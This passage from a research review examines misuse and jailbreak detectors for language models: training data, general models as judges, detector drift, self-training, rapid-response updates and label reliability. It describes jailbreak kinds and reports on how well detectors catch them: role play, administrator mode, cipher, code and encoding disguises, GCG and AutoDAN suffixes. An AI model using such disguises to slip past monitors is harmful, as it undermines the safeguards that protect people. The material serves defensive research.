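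A small amount of matching data may help a lot. Checkervarty's probes typically needed only 7 to 17 examples of one kind of conversation to gain half the improvement that examples of that kind could provide. If misuse probes are similar, a company that can collect even a few dozen varied attacks from its own deployment should do so before it generates another 100,000.

Training data that matches the deployment setting is still not enough if the detector can't use it, as Attention Tracker's failure shows. If a detector does badly in deployment, its developer should therefore check whether it can learn the task from deployment examples before paying for a better generator.

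### General models as detectors

A developer can also avoid attack data by asking a general-purpose language model whether a conversation is harmful. The developer doesn't train this model on a particular set of attacks, so it can't overfit to a generator's style.

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested this idea in BELLS, a benchmark for detectors. They collected 990 harmless, borderline and harmful prompts and made more than 5,000 variants with jailbreaks. They gave six general models a one-line instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, and compared them with five specialised detectors. The overall score was

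¼ × recall on direct requests + ¼ × recall on jailbreaks + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate)

A detector that never flags anything would score 0.5. The general models scored between 0.825 and 0.926, with GPT-4 the highest. The specialised detectors scored between 0.646 and 0.820, and the best of them, NVIDIA's NeMo, was itself GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt.

One specialised product, LLM Guard, caught most jailbreaks but missed every direct request in nine of the 11 harm categories. Its developers built it to detect jailbreaks, so BELLS partly tested it on a task it wasn't made for. Still, the blog post *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes products that flagged any request in a jailbreak template, even one for a hot chocolate recipe. These products had apparently learned to recognise the format of jailbreaks but little about which requests are harmful.

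GPT-4 also missed many harmful requests. It caught every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only 30% of the harmful requests for expert advice. A one-line instruction doesn't explain which advice is harmful, so a written policy might have helped.

The tests took place in early 2025, and specialised detectors have since improved. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems and largely withdrew the earlier conclusion for plainly worded requests. The specialised Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful prompts with no false alarms, and the general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% with a false alarm rate of 0.3%. Specialised detectors were typically about five times faster.

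General models still outperformed specialised detectors on jailbreaks, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. The median general model flagged 14.2% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, while the median specialised detector flagged 50.4%. Two specialised detectors beat every general model on prompt injection, but Waibl and colleagues had asked the general models to look for harm, not injected instructions.

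In an early run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model easily beat the other detectors, scoring about 97% on synthetic prompts that an uncensored Mistral model had written. After another model paraphrased the prompts, the Mistral detector's score fell to 94%, while the other detectors' scores barely changed. A general model may therefore have an unfair advantage on attacks that a closely related model wrote. Neither benchmark used deployment traffic or conversations with agents.

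### Where general models beat the Beam probe

Reflection AI's study does include such conversations. Alfano and colleagues gave three general models a detailed cyber policy, with 42 questions and examples for each, and asked them to score harmfulness from 0 to 100. The probe in this table is the final version, trained on all the data.

| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
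|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial AUROC on passages in the main test | 0.884 | 0.781 | 0.756 | 0.769 |
| Partial AUROC on whole conversations in the main test | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Partial AUROC on isolated security requests | 0.867 | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged at the 5% threshold | 0.56% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.09% |

The probe was clearly better at finding the harmful passage within a long session, and its lead was smaller at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm. All three general models did better than the probe on isolated requests, which came from an outside benchmark, and flagged fewer harmless coding sessions. The comparison on harmless sessions slightly favours the general models, because they judged each session as a whole while the probe could raise a false alarm at any token.

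The probe led on the tests that shared its training data's sources and labelling process, but trailed on the two outside collections. Some of its lead on the main test may therefore come from training on labels produced the same way. The general models were not trained on those labels and had to work from the policy.

The probe trained only on generated attacks scored 0.698 on deployment and vendor conversations. Kimi K3, a general model, scored about 0.80 on the whole main test, calculated in the same way. The two scores aren't directly comparable because about a third of the main test consists of generated conversations, which may be easier. They do suggest that a developer with no deployment data could do at least as well with a written policy and a good general model as with a probe trained only on generated attacks.

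Few companies could afford to have a large model reread every conversation, but they can afford to run a probe on every token. Kimi K3 needs roughly 208 billion arithmetic operations for each new token it reads, while the probe needs about 0.7 million. Such a small detector has limits, however. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

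General models can instead label training data before the detector is deployed. A language model labelled Beam's deployment conversations by answering a series of policy questions about each passage, using far more computation than a live monitor could. The probe then learned to approximate those labels with less computation. A company with plenty of traffic but no confirmed attacks could do the same, as long as its traffic contains enough misuse for the model to find.

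## How detectors cope with new kinds of attack

Attackers change their methods, so a detector that works on this month's traffic may miss more of next month's attacks. Some changes are gradual. A fraudster who can no longer get a script for posing as a bank employee on the phone might ask for help posing as a parcel company employee instead, and a detector trained on the earlier requests will probably recognise the new one. Other changes can be so abrupt that the training data contains nothing similar, such as when the fraudster starts writing in a cipher or a user wants help with a kind of crime that nobody considered when building the training set.

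A collection of real attacks goes out of date because it contains no attacks invented after it was gathered. A developer can generate fresh attacks at any time, but only with methods and aims that someone has thought to describe.

### How quickly a detector goes out of date

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how a detector's performance declines over time, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

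Piet and colleagues had no access to a company's traffic, so they reconstructed what it might have looked like. The harmless queries came from WildChat. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted templates with a gap for the harmful request and voted on how well they worked. The researchers recovered 76 templates and their vote counts from archived copies of the site, then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. They weighted about half the draws towards the templates with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the rest towards those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. Another 900 jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites. Almost none of the jailbreaks contained a harmful request, so the researchers inserted requests from existing collections.

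The votes only roughly indicate how often people used each template, and the inserted requests don't show what those people wanted. The dataset therefore records how disguises changed in 2023 but not how aims changed. It may also understate how much a detector's performance declines as attacks change, because nearly all the jailbreaks came from different sources than the harmless queries, which makes them easier to tell apart, and nobody was trying to get past this particular detector.

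### Retraining on the detector's own labels

To keep a detector current, Piet and colleagues tried self-training instead of having people label each week's traffic, which would be very expensive. Each week the current detector labelled the new prompts, and they retrained it on all the data collected so far, treating those labels as correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the miss rate over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining every week on the true labels did no better.

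A detector can learn from its own labels as long as it still recognises most of the changed attacks. Suppose attackers add a new opening paragraph to a known template. The detector flags the attack because the rest is familiar, and retraining on that label teaches it that the new opening is also typical of attacks. If attackers later rewrite the rest of the template, the detector can still recognise the opening.

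Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, worked out how small the changes have to be. Their theory concerns simple classifiers that keep a margin, or gap, between most examples and the boundary that separates the two classes. Let *s* be the furthest that any example moves between two rounds of retraining, as a fraction of that margin. For *s* below 1, with high probability,

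loss after retraining ≤ 2 / (1 − *s*) × loss before + lowest possible loss + sampling term

The multiplier is 4 if examples move by half the margin and 20 if they move by nine-tenths of it. As the movement approaches the full margin, the guarantee disappears. An attack that moves further than the margin can cross the boundary. The detector then labels it harmless and trains on that wrong label.

The multiplier also compounds with each round. With a multiplier of 4, an initial loss of 0.001 could exceed 1 after five rounds, even without the other two terms. Kumar and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially in the worst case, but Piet and colleagues retrained their detector about 40 times without seeing such growth.

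In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell male from female students in American school portraits from 1905 to 1935. It correctly classified 75% of portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised its accuracy to 77%, while self-training gradually forward through the years in between raised it to 84%.

Self-training did not help when the change was made "gradual" by mixing a growing share of the final images into the old ones. New jailbreaks can spread in the same way, which is a concern for misuse detectors. Few people use a new template at first and many do later, but the template is as unfamiliar to the detector on its hundredth use as on its first. Much of the change in JailbreaksOverTime is of this kind, as templates gain and lose popularity. Self-training presumably worked there because the new templates resembled the old ones.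 Even the detector that was never retrained caught over 94% of jailbreaks in the last month.

It worked less well when the starting detector was weaker. The table shows recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Starting detector | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-billion-parameter model, one month of labelled data | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
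| The same model, one week of labelled data | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| A model about a third of the size, one month | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Three-billion-parameter model with only a final layer trained, one month | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

Piet and colleagues ran most of these comparisons only once, so the small drops could be due to chance. But in the last three rows, self-training recovered little or none of what training on true labels recovered. A company that wants to rely on self-training needs to start with a good detector and a reasonable amount of human labelling.

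### Testing whether a suspected jailbreak works

Self-training can make a detector worse at catching attacks that use an entirely new method. If the detector gives such an attack a low score, it labels the attack harmless. The next round of training uses that label, which makes the detector more likely to miss similar attacks.

Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, active monitoring, which tests what a jailbreak does instead of how it is worded. It starts with prompts whose answers OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it. The system then inserts ten known harmful questions into that text, one at a time and each from a different category of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to another model. If the answers cover at least five categories, the surrounding text is probably a reusable jailbreak. If the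 model refuses or keeps answering the original request, the text probably isn't one.

They tested both systems on two automated attacks that were not in the dataset: GCG suffixes, which also appeared in SusFactor's test, and a method called AutoDAN.

| Attack | Prompts | Caught by the self-trained detector | Caught by active monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1,200 | 12% | 59% |
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 9% | 40% |

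About a quarter of the GCG prompts never got a harmful answer, so active monitoring did not flag them. It caught 79% of those that did. Most of its other misses occurred because the language model couldn't separate the request from a string of nonsense.

Active monitoring caught only 81.5% of the ordinary jailbreaks in the dataset at a false-positive rate of 1%, far fewer than the self-trained detector. It also needs the model's answer and up to ten further queries, so it is better suited to finding new methods than to blocking them. It finds only disguises that work for many requests, so it would miss the fraudster in the bank example, who uses a plausible story and no jailbreak.

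### Leaving whole types of attack out of training

Developers can estimate how a detector will handle new methods by leaving a known method out of its training data. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, did this with the small language model BERT and about 1,500 jailbreaks, mostly from online communities. With every type in the training data, the detector missed 1.7% of jailbreaks.

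| Type left out of training | Missed |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a character | 4% |
| Telling the model to act as a superior model | 0% |
| Invoking an administrator mode | 0% |
| Asking the model to simulate being jailbroken | 4% |
| Giving a moral argument for breaking the rules | 8% |

These results are encouraging, but the types left out were not very new to the detector. The three in the middle belong to one family, so when one was left out, the training data still contained the other two. The moral arguments were the most distinctive type and had the highest miss rate. Hawkins and colleagues also labelled only a few hundred jailbreaks by type and sorted the rest with classifiers that were just over 80% accurate, so some examples of each "missing" type probably remained in the training data.

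Larger changes to the form of an attack lower detection rates much more. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's detector LlamaGuard 100 plainly worded harmful requests, and it caught 72% of them. It caught 50% when they wrapped the same requests in a jailbreak template, 20% when they embedded them in program code, and 12% when they encoded them as strings of letters and digits.

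Adding examples of a new attack usually enables a detector to catch it, but can make the detector worse at catching other attacks. *Beyond AUROC* examines a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. When it monitored the model Llama 3, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it caught 0.2% of one kind of suffix attack. Replacing 200 of the reference prompts with examples of that attack raised this to 100%, but average recall on 11 other kinds of attack fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On the model Mistral, the same replacement lowered recall on the suffix attack from 43.8% to 32.4% and average recall on the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Developers therefore need to retest a detector on old attacks after updating it for a new one.

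### How new the new attacks are

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that most new jailbreaks reuse old tricks, which would let a generator cover them in advance by combining those tricks. The researchers extracted 16,901 "skills", such as posing as an academic, from the attacks in 32 papers and condensed them into about 400. They report that skills from attacks published before mid-August 2024 were enough to describe those in later attacks, usually with five to seven old skills for each new one. The descriptions improved as more attacks were added to the collection, but the improvement eventually levelled off.

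*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) also finds little sign of escalation. Real users' jailbreaks were not much more complex than ordinary conversations, and this did not change over time, although a simple attack can still be new.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* has weaknesses as evidence for relying on generated attacks. It is easier to describe an attack in terms of old tricks after seeing it than to recognise it beforehand. Dabas and colleagues also used their collection of attack skills to train chatbots to refuse, not to train a separate detector. The collection covers ways to disguise a harmful request but not the purposes behind such requests, so it can't help a generator produce attacks whose purposes nobody has listed.

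### Multiplying a few observed attacks

A company can also wait for a new attack method to appear and then train its detector on generated variants of it. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested this approach on six jailbreak strategies, generating 1,000 variants of one successful attack for each. Retraining the detector on these variants cut the success rate of further attacks with the same strategies more than 240-fold.

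*Rapid Response* also tested altered attack strategies, to imitate attackers who adapt. For example, the observed attacks might use one cipher and the altered ones Morse code. The success rate of the altered attacks fell more than 15-fold. When the researchers only repeated the observed attack in the training data, an average of 12% of attacks across the original and altered strategies still succeeded. When they used 1,000 variants of it instead, about 1.3% did.

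These figures come from a benchmark in which researchers chose the alterations in advance, so no attacker could study the updated detector and respond. The researchers also assumed that the company could identify successful attacks afterwards.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples. The system keeps all those that the current detector gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, along with some easier ones. It then trains a new detector on everything it has kept since the first update.

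Ming and colleagues published results for six threats, in the order Sangfor dealt with them. The test examples came mostly from customers' traffic and excluded those the generator had imitated.

| New threat | What was new | F1 just before its update | F1 just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | Disguise | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Misinformation about territorial claims | Aim | 0.25 | 0.99 |
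| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | Aim | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Help with gambling | Aim | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Role play | Disguise | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | Disguise | 0.69 | 0.97 |

This is good evidence that generated attacks can work on deployment traffic when real examples from that traffic guide the generator. The detector also kept what it had learned, since the last version scored at least 0.96 on all six threats. The scores may be slightly too high, because the system decides whether a detector is ready for release using its F1 on the new threat, perhaps measured on the same test examples.

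Updating Sangfor's detector for one new threat did little to prepare it for the next. On requests disguised in mathematical symbols, the original detector scored 0.58. Five updates for other threats raised the score to 0.69, and the update for this disguise raised it to 0.97. These results are much less encouraging than those of Hawkins and colleagues, partly because Sangfor worked on threats that had already got past its detector.

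New uses can also cause false alarms. The original detector caught 97% of the harmful role-play requests, but it flagged 67% of the harmless ones. It needed training on more harmless role play, which a generator can supply as easily as attacks.

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and the system handled 14. It failed twice on the remaining one, which involved attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that generate the examples write that language poorly. Sangfor's staff took over that case.

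### Noticing the first example

Developers can't respond to a new attack until somebody notices it. Ming and colleagues explain that Sangfor's staff learn of new disguises from customers, internal testers, research papers and security forums. They learn of new aims mostly from customer complaints, as when a bank finds gambling requests that the detector let through. The system also looks for conversations unlike anything in its training data, and shows them to staff once it has found a group of at least 30. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a detector that searches for newly published attack research and adds a summary of each method to its reference material.

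AdaptiveGuard, built by Yang and colleagues, retrains itself whenever a prompt looks unusual. It typically needed only two small updates to reach its best performance on a new jailbreak. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on Sangfor's threats, it never reacted to either kind of misinformation. Those requests are ordinary sentences on subjects the detector hadn't been trained on, so their form didn't look suspicious.

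Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for new attack methods in a series of attacks instead of a single prompt. For each known method, their test measures how unusual the last ten attacks would be if they had come from that method. It raises an alarm when the attacks look too unusual for every known method three times in a row. The test detected 46% of switches to a new method, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole series detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 series that came from a single known method.

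Whether these tests detected a new method depended almost entirely on how much it differed from the closest known one. Missing a method similar to a known one may not matter much, since the existing detector might catch it anyway. A more serious limitation is that the test starts with a series of attacks from one source. In real traffic, attacks by different people are mixed together and first have to be separated from harmless conversations.

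### From first sighting to updated detector

The invented service from earlier has 100,000 conversations and 100 attacks a day, and in this example a new method accounts for five of those attacks. The times for the last three steps come from Sangfor.

| Step | Time | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the new method | Unknown, possibly months | Bug-bounty reports, customers' complaints, active monitoring |
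| Collect 30 examples | 6 days if the company spots every attack, 30 days if it spots one in five | Generating variants from a single example |
| Confirm the threat and describe it | 2 hours | Little, because people do this |
| Generate and check training data | 8 hours | Already automated |
| Train the detector | 6 hours, or about 14 if it needs a second round of training | A smaller detector or more computing power |

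Sangfor's last three steps take 16 to 24 hours, while its staff used to need 40 to 90 hours to label data and retrain by hand. Generated data therefore saves up to about three days at this stage. In the example, starting from one observed attack instead of 30 would save more than that, and noticing the method sooner could save more still. With only one attack, however, staff have less evidence that it is a new method and not one person's odd request, and the generated variants may copy its incidental features.

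Attacks generated from a written policy provide training data on a new kind of attack without delay, but only if the policy's writers anticipated its method or aim. Solicited attacks can reveal a method before criminals use it. Observed attacks are available the same day if someone spots them. Confirmed attacks usually arrive last, because each one needs an investigation. When attacks change gradually, a detector can train on its own labels instead of waiting for human ones.

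How long a company can take to update a detector depends on the harm. *Rapid Response* points out that quick updates work best when each failure does little damage and an attacker needs the model's help over a long period. A phone-fraud gang that uses a chatbot every day would lose its access after a week or two. Someone who needs a single answer about a pathogen would have it before the company updated the detector, so a detector for that kind of misuse has to recognise a new method the first time anyone tries it.

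## How reliable the labels are

Recall and false-positive rates measure how well a detector's output matches the labels, so wrong labels distort both. A detector trained on wrong labels also learns to repeat the mistakes. The four kinds of attack data get their labels in different ways, and each has its own typical errors.

### Confirmed attacks and the cases nobody found

Investigators' labels are the most trustworthy because investigators can use evidence from outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to develop malware. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups partly because the users posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for those groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another case, in which investigators found online activity that matched tactics a user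 had described to ChatGPT.

This work takes time. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report*, published in September 2026, covers operations that the company disrupted as far back as December 2025. Anthropic's staff had the labels for these operations earlier, but outside developers had to wait up to nine months.

Investigators also usually reach conclusions about a person or an account, while a detector needs a label for each conversation. The Russian drone team used most of its accounts only for ordinary freelance jobs, so a developer who labelled everything from the team's accounts as an attack would teach the detector to flag routine programming.

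The larger problem is that a company's investigated cases, published or not, include only the misuse that somebody noticed. Unpublished cases are probably more ordinary than published ones. Anthropic said in an Associated Press story carried by WDBO that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found.

Suppose a service has 100 cases of misuse, and its investigators know about 70 of them. A new detector works much like the one that found most of those 70.

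| | Known cases | Unknown cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 63 | 6 | 69 |
| Missed | 7 | 24 | 31 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The developer can test only on the known cases and measures a recall of 63/70, or 90%. The true recall is 69%. Random checks would eventually reveal the gap. But if these are the 100 cases on the invented day with 100,000 conversations, someone who read 10,000 random conversations would see only about three of the 30 unknown cases, and might not recognise them.

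Cases that began with a victim's complaint or a tip from another company have less of this bias, since no detector had to find them first. A company could therefore measure recall separately on those cases. If recall is much lower on them than on cases a detector found, the overall recall estimate is probably too high.

### Observed attacks and "harmless" traffic

People who collect observed attacks rarely know whether the writer was joking, testing the model or planning a crime, and they often don't check whether the text is an attack at all.

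Piet and colleagues reused an older collection of jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites. After they removed duplicates, 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks remained, but only 938 were jailbreaks that a user could combine with any harmful request. Many of the rest were long role-play stories meant to produce sexual content. Others were harmful requests with no jailbreak, instructions for fellow users, or harmless prompts. The original collectors had a broader definition and weren't building a detector, so the labels on the other 65% weren't necessarily wrong. But a developer who trained on those labels would get a detector for a much vaguer category than jailbreaks.

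Whether a failed jailbreak counts as an attack is also a matter of definition. A company looking for malicious users wants to flag failed attempts, while one that only wants to stop harmful answers can ignore them. Piet and colleagues let their detector classify failed jailbreaks either way.

Labeling errors in the harmless examples are easier to overlook. Developers often treat ordinary traffic as harmless because almost all of it is. Suppose a pool of 100,000 "harmless" conversations contains 100 cases of unnoticed misuse. A perfect detector would flag only those 100, but the developer would count them all as false alarms and measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That is twice the share of all traffic that Anthropic's production system flagged.

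A pool of real prompts can contain more misuse than a detector is set to flag. Piet and colleagues took about 19,700 prompts from WildChat, had a model answer them, and read the roughly 1,200 prompts whose answers OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks, or 0.27% of the pool, and probably missed some that the model refused to answer. If they had left the 54 in the pool and set a threshold to flag 0.1% of it, even a detector that ranked every jailbreak above every harmless prompt would have flagged only about 20 of them and missed the other 34.

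The same errors can get into training data. SusFactor's developers used almost 25,000 WildChat prompts as harmless examples. At the rate Piet and colleagues found, nearly 70 of those would be jailbreaks, unless the developers removed them first.

### One label for a whole batch

Developers often label solicited attacks as malicious because testers were paid to attack. But testers also ask harmless questions to learn how a system behaves, and some of their attempted attacks end up as ordinary requests.

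The test set that Alfano and colleagues used for the Beam probe includes 431 sessions from Gray Swan. The published detection rates imply that 57 of these, or 13%, contained nothing labelled harmful. Gray Swan may have supplied some harmless sessions on purpose, but a developer who labelled the whole batch as attacks would have mislabelled all 57.

Even in a real attack, much of the text is harmless. Judging by the figures across all sources, nearly two-thirds of the passages in the harmful test conversations were harmless, such as refusals and unrelated work. A single "harmful" label for each conversation would therefore be wrong for most passages. This is a serious problem for a detector that has to stop a response at the right moment, though it matters little for one that only decides whether to review an account. When Alfano and colleagues trained probes on whole-conversation labels,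 the probes became slightly better at recognising harmful conversations and much worse at finding the harmful passages.

A generated attack usually gets its label from the instruction given to the generator, even if the generator refused or wrote about something else. Sharma and colleagues therefore filtered out refusals. In an attack on a live target, the target may also refuse, so Alfano and colleagues ignored the attack's objective when they labelled what the target did.

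### How often people agree

Having people read every example is the obvious remedy, but how well it works depends on the examples. Researchers usually measure agreement between two people with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, two people labelled the same 500 prompts and agreed on 94.4% of them. Both labelled most of the prompts harmful, so they would have agreed on about 69% by chance. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was therefore (0.944 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69), or about 0.82. The project then assigned only one person to each of the remaining 10,254 prompts.

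Agreement is much lower on borderline prompts. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, trained a classifier on part of the WildGuard data and selected prompts that the classifier rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. Six university students labelled these prompts without seeing the original labels, typically spending about a minute on each. Kappa was 0.55 on 225 prompts that more than one student labelled.

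The students disagreed with WildGuard's labels on 27.5% of the prompts. They labelled 15.2% of all prompts harmful where WildGuard's label was safe, and 12.3% safe where it was harmful. Disguises seem to have caused many of WildGuard's mistaken safe labels. Among prompts written as jailbreaks, 18.7% went from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others.

These prompts were chosen for being difficult, so the error rate in the whole dataset is presumably far lower. The students also disagreed with one another, so some of the 27.5% must be their mistakes. Even so, when Ferrao and colleagues trained the same model on the same prompts with the students' labels instead of the originals, its average F1 on other data rose from 0.800 to 0.811. Such a small gain from changing more than a quarter of the labels suggests that a detector can tolerate many errors on borderline examples if they go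 in both directions.

### How Reflection AI labels a conversation

People can't read a million passages, so Alfano and colleagues used a language model as a judge, with an unusually careful procedure.

The model first reads the whole conversation and divides it into chunks, the passages that the probe's scores refer to. It chooses the boundaries from a list of candidates based on paragraphs, sentences and the structure of any code. A new chunk begins where the user's aim or the model's behaviour changes.

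The judge then applies a fixed graph of questions about the cyber policy to each chunk, along with the conversation before it. Each answer determines the next question, and every path ends in "harmful" or "harmless". If an answer is unclear, the judge moves to more specific questions or follows both paths. It labels the chunk only if every outcome it can reach is the same. The probe still processes unlabelled chunks as context during training, but its scores on them don't count.

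A similar graph for the bank example might contain two questions, first whether the user wants a script that impersonates a real bank, and then whether the script is for training staff. The first answer is yes, but the second might be unclear once the user wants the warnings removed. The judge would then follow both possible answers, one to "harmless" and the other to "harmful", and the request would get no label.

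In the test data, the judge left only 99 of about 117,000 requests and responses unlabelled, fewer than one in 1,000. The policy may be detailed enough to settle nearly every case, or the judge may be confident in cases where experts would disagree. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

### What agreement between judges can establish

When every path through the graph leads to the same label, the judge's doubts didn't affect the outcome, but the label can still be wrong. If the judge fails to recognise a destructive command, it will confidently give the wrong answer to the question about that command, so it won't open a second path.

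Alfano and colleagues found signs of such errors. Many of the passages in harmful conversations that the probe had flagged but the judge had labelled harmless appeared to be harmful, so some of the probe's apparent false alarms were probably correct. The researchers didn't count these cases or change the labels. Their check also couldn't reveal harmful passages that both the probe and the judge missed, which are the most likely errors for a probe that learned from the judge.

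High agreement can also make labels look more reliable than they are. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models to judge the same responses in six languages. On advice in fields such as finance, Command-A gave the same safety verdict in 98.67% of comparisons between languages. But it judged almost every response safe, and its agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09.

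Many developers use several different models instead. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, three models labelled each response by majority vote. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) accepted a label only if three models agreed on it, and sent disputed cases to people. This would work well if the models made their mistakes independently.

They don't. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. The ten judges consisted of five small open models, each with two different prompts. The average correlation between two judges' errors, *ρ*, was 0.206. The number of independent judges who would provide as much evidence as *n* such judges is roughly

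*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

The ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent judges, calculated as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206). Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Two copies of one small model that differed only in the random seed used in training also shared many errors. Asking a single judge repeatedly, as in Reflection AI's procedure, probably provides even less independent evidence.

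The task in these experiments was to compare responses, so the exact numbers may not apply to misuse labels. But other studies found the same pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and its best single judge did better than the whole panel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models share more of their errors, so using better judges won't necessarily reduce shared errors.

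*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most worrying results for attack data. It compares the verdicts of four older safety judges with people's labels on 6,642 responses to harmful requests, most of them disguised by automated attacks. The judges' accuracy was close to chance, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. However, the test was very hard because it included only responses that another judge had already flagged, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge would get right.

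Sending only disputed cases to people leaves the mistakes that labellers share uncorrected. *DT-Guard* (2026) partly avoids this by taking several votes when a model's label conflicts with the original one. If the votes unanimously favour a change, experts check it. If they are split, the example goes into a separate "borderline" class. A developer could also have people check a random sample of the labels on which all labellers agreed, to at least estimate how many are wrong.

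### Which way model judges err

When researchers have compared model judges with people, the judges have mostly raised too many false alarms. For *SARSteer* (2025), people labelled 500 responses from models that take spoken input. The judge labelled 43 responses unsafe that people had labelled safe, and missed only three unsafe ones. It flagged these 43 because of their topic rather than their content.

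*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports a similar check of Claude Sonnet 3.5 as a judge, on 855 responses from AI agents with a memory of earlier tasks. The judge caught 175 of 177 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 112 safe ones. If a developer used these labels for training, 39% of the "harmful" examples would be harmless. Reflection AI's judge seems to have made the opposite error in at least some cases, so developers can't assume that a judge's errors will mostly be false alarms.

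Models and people can disagree about a label without either being clearly wrong. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compares the majority vote of five models with that of three people on 500 responses. The two votes differed on harm in 39 cases. In 24 of these, the harm was borderline in severity, in ten it depended on the cultural context, and in only five had the models made a plain error.

### Requests that stay ambiguous

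Experts disagree about borderline requests too. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) asked three security researchers to rate 430 requests to demonstrate a known software flaw. Defenders need such demonstrations to test their systems, but attackers can build on them. The ratings measured how much work would remain to turn a correct answer into an attack, from level 1, where the answer shows only that the flaw exists, to level 4, where it is almost ready to use.

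Two experts gave the same rating 52.5% of the time. When Saebo and colleagues counted levels 1 and 2 as safe and 3 and 4 as risky, the experts agreed 82.4% of the time. The experts had detailed guidelines and averaged more than five years' experience, so better training would probably not remove all the disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns mental health, cites earlier research in which experts often failed to resolve disagreements between ordinary annotators and introduced new disagreements based on their professional perspectives.

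The ratings reflected how much a demonstration helped in building an attack. Saebo and colleagues asked two AI models to turn demonstrations into working attacks. With a level 4 demonstration, each model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 and 21 without a demonstration. At level 1, neither model succeeded on any of the nine tasks added for this test. But the ratings describe what an answer would enable, so even a correctly rated request could come from either a defender or an attacker.

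Model judges have the same difficulty. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had their six judges sort requests into safe, dual-use and unsafe. No judge labeled more than 8% of the requests involving violence and crime safe. For requests for advice in regulated fields or for automated decisions about people, the share labeled safe ranged from 13% to 81%, depending on the judge.

This kind of disagreement can persist even if everyone understands the text perfectly, because labeling an ambiguous prompt "harmful" or "harmless" means guessing about the sender. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) groups prompts into sets of three on the same topic, with one benign prompt, one malicious prompt and one dual-use prompt that could plausibly be either. Four students checked, among other things, that each dual-use prompt had both harmless and harmful uses.

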